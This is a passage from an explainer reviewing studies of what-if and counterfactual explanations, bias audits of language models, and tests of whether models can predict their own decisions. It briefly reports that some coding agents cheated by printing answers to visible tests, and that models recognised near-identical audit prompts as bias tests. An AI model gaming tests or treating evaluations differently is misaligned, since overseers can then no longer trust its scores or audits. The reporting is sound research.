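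This is the best evidence that what-if exploration helps people predict a model, but it doesn't show how. The recorded times include using the page to answer the questions, so participants may have been able to enter a change and read off the result. An applicant with such a tool could do the same, but she would be looking up the answer rather than predicting it. Some of the benefit may also come from spending 60% to 70% more time on the task.

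A much larger experiment found no benefit for decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave each of three tasks to 1,296 people. Two tasks were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release, and the third was to guess someone's profession from a short biography. Some participants saw the model's prediction with the important attributes highlighted. Others could also change the attributes, or delete words from the biography, and see how the prediction changed.

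People with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for people with static ones. They didn't make better decisions, and they agreed with the model's wrong predictions just as often. In the two crime tasks, they still considered the assistance more useful. They were also more likely to name demographic attributes as important to their own decisions (age in one task, race and sex in the other). Liu and colleagues worry that exploration may reinforce existing biases. The evidence is only suggestive, since race was among the three attributes most strongly correlated with reoffending in one of the data sets.

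People with a tool don't necessarily use it well. In pilot interviews for the same study, some participants hardly touched the controls, while others played with them for a long time. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." A better display may reduce wasted attempts. In *Outcome-Explorer* (2021), users of an interactive causal diagram made an average of 3.0 changes to attributes that had no effect on the output, compared with 5.7 for users of SHAP.

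People who explore a model interactively can also misjudge how much they know. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used an interactive dashboard to look for bias in a job-matching algorithm. Most found the group at the greatest disadvantage, but the median score on a test of understanding was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after them. Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the dashboard depended on their earlier familiarity with the subject rather than their scores, and their recorded clicks predicted neither the ratings nor the scores. The study had no static version for comparison, so it can't show that interaction caused the mismatch. It is still a reason to be careful with studies that only ask users for their opinions, such as *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), in which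 20 participants found it useful to explore counterfactuals for an image model.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people to predict what the model would do, while Liu and colleagues asked them to predict what a defendant would do. One of the models in the second study was correct on about 68% of cases like its training data. Someone who understood that model perfectly could predict all its outputs but still not know which were wrong, unless they had information about the defendants that the model lacked.

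Whether explanations help can also depend on the task. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues let all participants edit hotel reviews and see how a model's confidence that the review was fake or genuine changed. Some also saw the weight that a linear model gave each word, but only during the participants' training. In the test, this group guessed the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had never seen the weights (chance is 50%). They were better at editing reviews to lower the model's confidence, reducing it by 8.9 points on average instead of 5.9. They seem to have learned a few words that mattered without learning how all the words add up. Their edits changed the model's decision on only 16% of reviews, compared with 15% for the other group.

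The kind of model matters as well. In a linear model, a change in one attribute moves the score by the same amount for everyone, so people can apply what they learn from one applicant to others. Both large experiments on interactive tools used linear models. With the small model, someone who experimented only with Case A would learn that raising x2 raises the score, which is false for half of all other cases. For complex models, an explanation of the whole model may therefore be more useful than explanations of single predictions. When Arora and colleagues replaced the linear model with BERT, a neural network for text, LIME and integrated gradients didn't help people lower its confidence, but the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT did.

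More attributes make a model harder to predict, but not in every study. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others on property prices, in which people could simulate a linear model with two attributes but not one with eight. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between formulas with three and six weights, or between trees with two and three levels. Their participants only had to predict which of two classes the model would choose, which people can often do by looking at the two or three largest influences, whereas predicting a price requires adding up all of them.

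People also start with beliefs about how a sensible model would behave. If an admissions model favours high grades, most people will guess that without an explanation. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked what would happen if, for instance, "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants were already good at predicting the model before they saw any explanations, which left little room for improvement. Beliefs can also make a model harder to predict when it behaves unexpectedly. One of the models in the study by Liu and colleagues associated violent offences with complying with the terms of release, and a pilot participant thought it should be the reverse.

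Memory accounts for some of the remaining differences. Students told Hase and Bansal that by the time of the test they had trouble remembering what they had learned, and the decision trees for wine and mushrooms were much more useful when people could look at them than when they had to remember them. A bank that wants applicants to anticipate its decisions should let them keep the explanation.

Some of these experiments were too small to detect modest effects. Hase and Bansal had only a few students for most combinations of data and method, so the explanations may have helped even where they found no effect. Larger tests with people are slow and expensive, and some researchers now use language models alongside human judges, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

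## What-if questions about language models

People may also want to explain a language model's own predictions. Suppose a bank describes each applicant in a paragraph and asks a language model whether to approve the loan. The paragraph has no column for age, so to find out what the model would decide if the applicant were older, someone has to edit the text, for example from "a 30-year-old woman" to "a 60-year-old woman", and run the model again.

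The effect of changing an input is harder to interpret for text than for tabular data, because many different texts can express the same value. A description can convey that someone is a woman with the word "female", a pronoun or a first name, and the model may respond differently to each. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that every edit therefore changes the wording as well as the attribute. In its test of DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%.

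Outputs can also vary when the text stays the same. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it might approve an application on one run and decline it on the next. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a measurement in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly avoids this noise, but they aren't available for many commercial models, and the alternative is to run each version many times.

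### Changing only the stated age, race or gender

The best-known audit of this kind is Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested the company's own model, Claude 2.0:

1. A language model wrote templates for yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a visa or make a job offer, with blanks for age, race and gender. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. The researchers kept 70 of the 96 templates.
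2. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages (from 20 to 100), five races and three genders, which made 9 · 5 · 3 · 70 = 9,450 prompts.
3. They recorded the probability of "yes" for each prompt and converted it to log-odds.
4. They estimated how much each attribute changed the log-odds on average, compared with a white 60-year-old man.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavoured people over 60. Those effects were smaller when the prompts implied race and gender through a name instead of stating them, though both versions gave age as a number. Rewriting the templates in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal removed most of the differences, and the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

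These averages resemble partial dependence, so opposite effects in different decisions could cancel out. Tamkin and colleagues checked this for age and found that its effect was negative or neutral in almost every decision. Some of their prompts are also off-data. One template describes an accountant with a few years of experience who would be a junior employee. A 90-year-old would be a very unusual applicant for that job, so a lower probability of "yes" may partly be a response to the odd combination. The researchers did remove templates about children to avoid prompts about a 90-year-old child.

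### How large a change has to be

Yang and colleagues ran the same 70 decisions on two of Meta's open Llama models. They compared the effects of 14 changes of age, race or gender with the effects of paraphrases that altered about as much of the text. Some of the demographic effects were large, up to 1 in log-odds, which would raise a probability from 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 was significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing. This shows that a large raw difference is weak evidence on its own, though it doesn't refute the results for Claude 2.0, a different model.

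The paraphrases have to change as much text as the edit does, because longer edits change more answers. When a small Llama model judged whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Rerunning the unedited prompt isn't a good enough comparison. In tests of four kinds of edit to medical descriptions, 14 of 24 results exceeded the variation between identical runs, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the effect of a paraphrase.

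However, a test that compares only the size of changes can miss a small but consistent bias. Paraphrases may push some answers up and others down, while a change of gender may push nearly all of them slightly in one direction. Yang and colleagues found such a bias when they asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did, because the model strongly favored one answer for most biographies. A shift of 0.5 could easily change the answer in a borderline case.

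### Audits of newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the person's name, which signalled race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests, including in hiring, where Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants'. Being at the top of a list raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect on rankings.

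The study also found a problem with making the applications in an audit too similar. When four applications differed only in the names, or only in a hobby, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These ties don't show how a model would treat applicants with different records. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used lists in which the applicants' qualifications varied and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models called only 2% of those requests bias tests when asked the open question.

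Young and Matthews tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on pain treatment. They compared the models' answers for patients of four races and both sexes with the answers for a white man who had the same case, using the same random seed for both so that chance would affect them as similarly as possible. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The results are more convincing for pain ratings than for opioids. In an earlier study of four models, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

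The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration gave the same white man the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another did so in 93%, although some of that gap may come from differences in software and prompt format. An audit of one configuration is therefore a poor guide to another. Neither of these newer audits varied age, so they don't show whether current models still disfavour older people.

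### Testing a model's account of itself

Unlike a tree ensemble, a language model can produce an explanation of its own answer when asked. The explanation may sound reasonable but have little to do with how the model reached the answer. But if the explanation implies what the model would do with a different input, we can check that prediction by running the model on that input.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses a test like the counterfactual one that Hase and Bansal gave to students, but a second language model makes the predictions. The model under study reads a passage, answers a question about it and explains its answer. The predictor receives the passage, question and answer, and predicts how the model under study will answer another question about the same passage, first without the explanation and then with it.

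The researchers used 1,204 pairs of questions and three fairly small open models, with GPT-5-mini as the predictor. Some explanations were attributions. Software altered parts of the passage to find which most influenced the answer, and a template put the result into words. Other explanations were rationales that the model wrote itself. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct guesses.

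| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of that help probably came from what it revealed about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for their own reasoning. In one published example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question is when that office was founded. A predictor that reads this needs to know little about the model to predict its answer. The experiment also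 doesn't test whether an explanation predicts the effect of changing one attribute, because the second question was just another question about the passage.

### The smallest change that would flip the decision

A stricter test is to ask a model for a counterfactual explanation of its own decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models small tabular tasks in words, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They ran each model on every combination of values, 1,920 of them in the income task, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each decision. They then asked the model for a change that would flip its decision, and ran the model on the altered case in a new conversation, where its earlier answer couldn't influence it.

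When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the decision, 97% of the proposed changes flipped it in the income task. But the changes were much larger than necessary. On average, o3 overshot the smallest successful change by 0.16, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two people. That is equivalent to about 25 years if only age changed. o3 also set the area and the numbers of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms to their maximums in nearly half of its attempts to get a house valued above $1.5 million.

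When asked for the *smallest* change, the models instead tended to change too little, and only 36% of their changes in the income task worked. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest successful change 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Unstable decisions don't explain the failures. For one Llama model, 91% of the changes that failed still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for the stronger models, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases when asked to. In 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning, Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to predict its own decision, and the reasoning often referred to some other model's decision boundary. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

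All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, if a chatbot tells an applicant that £2,000 more income would have been enough, the applicant should ask for a rerun with that income before relying on the chatbot's answer.

### Training models to predict their own changes

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a study first released in 2025, added such training. They kept one model, Qwen3-8B, fixed as the target and trained a copy of it to predict the results of two kinds of experiment:

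- **Removing part of the input.** The target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The copy had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.
- **Altering internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. While the target completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the completion would change, for instance from France to Italy.

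They also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same task. The table shows how often each got the whole prediction right.

| Predictor of Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | Activations altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without the training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in 8.6% of the hint questions, although the answer changed in about half of them. Training helped the copy more than it helped the other model. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can.

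The copy's success on the hint questions may have a simpler explanation. It started out with the same tendencies as the target, so it could predict what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama would often choose a different answer. This similarity to the target helps the copy make accurate forecasts, but it doesn't require any insight into how the target works. The hints also all had the same form, so the result doesn't show that the copy could predict the effect of changing an applicant's age.

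### Language models as readers of explanations

Language models can also help explain tabular models, for example by turning a SHAP chart into a paragraph. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations of a tree ensemble that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the paragraphs and then acted as the readers.

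In the what-if task, the researchers altered the three attributes with the largest contributions, and the readers predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP values alone and 57.9% with the text as well, not a significant difference. Always answering "rise" would have scored 46.7%. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the text added little because the SHAP values already contained the direction. But a contribution doesn't reliably show which way the forecast will move when an attribute changes, so the readers may have done poorly because neither source gave them that information.

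In another task, the readers estimated how far off each forecast was. Their accuracy was 45.0% without a text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with a text about a different week. Both kinds of text seemed to make them slightly more confident, but the increase for the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that any fluent text raises confidence is at most suggestive.

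The clearest effect of the texts was harmful, as they made readers less likely to notice unreliable forecasts. The researchers replaced recent electricity use with values that made no sense for the season, such as very low use in winter, and asked readers whether the forecast was reliable. Readers flagged 30% of these cases as unreliable without a text, but only 15% with one. The texts described the contributions accurately but presented the strange inputs as normal. A separate check for unusual inputs, placed before the text, would be a sensible precaution.

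A language model can also read the tabular model itself, if software prints it as text. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, wrote 200 tests of whether GPT-4o could answer questions from this printed form alone. One printed model was

y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01.

When x0 is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the language model correctly predicts the output, 2 · 2.98 + 0.01 = 5.97. It failed to find the x0 that would produce a given output, although that takes only a subtraction and a division.

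GPT-4o passed 69% of the 157 held-out tests for linear regression and 17% for TabPFN, an accurate neural network whose printed form reveals little about its predictions. The researchers then had coding agents invent models that were accurate and easy to read by this measure. GPT-4o passed 71% of the tests for one of them, HingeEBM, which predicted almost as well as TabPFN.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the printed form describes the model exactly. HingeEBM prints a simplified formula but makes its predictions with a more detailed one. Some tests compare answers with the formula that generated the data, not with the trained model. Some coding agents also cheated by printing the answers to the tests they could see. The researchers noticed because those models did much worse on the held-back tests.

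### What these readers can show about people

None of the experiments that used language models as predictors or readers tested people in those roles. If a language model predicts better with an explanation, the text probably contains useful information, provided it doesn't give away the answer. A person might overlook or forget that information, as the students in Hase and Bansal's study did. A language model's failures are just as hard to generalize to people, since an analyst with a calculator could solve the equation that the language model could not.

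Lukassen and colleagues expect people to be even more easily swayed by fluent text, but didn't test this. They also cite evidence that language models agree with human judges about broad qualities of an explanation but are less reliable at checking numbers, which is much of what a what-if question requires. Researchers can use language models to compare many formats cheaply, but they should test the promising ones on the people who will read them.

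Sometimes the intended reader is a language model. Singh and colleagues gave their new models to software agents that analyse data, and the agents' scores rose by 8% to 73%. GPT-4o scored each analysis by comparing it with one that human experts had written.
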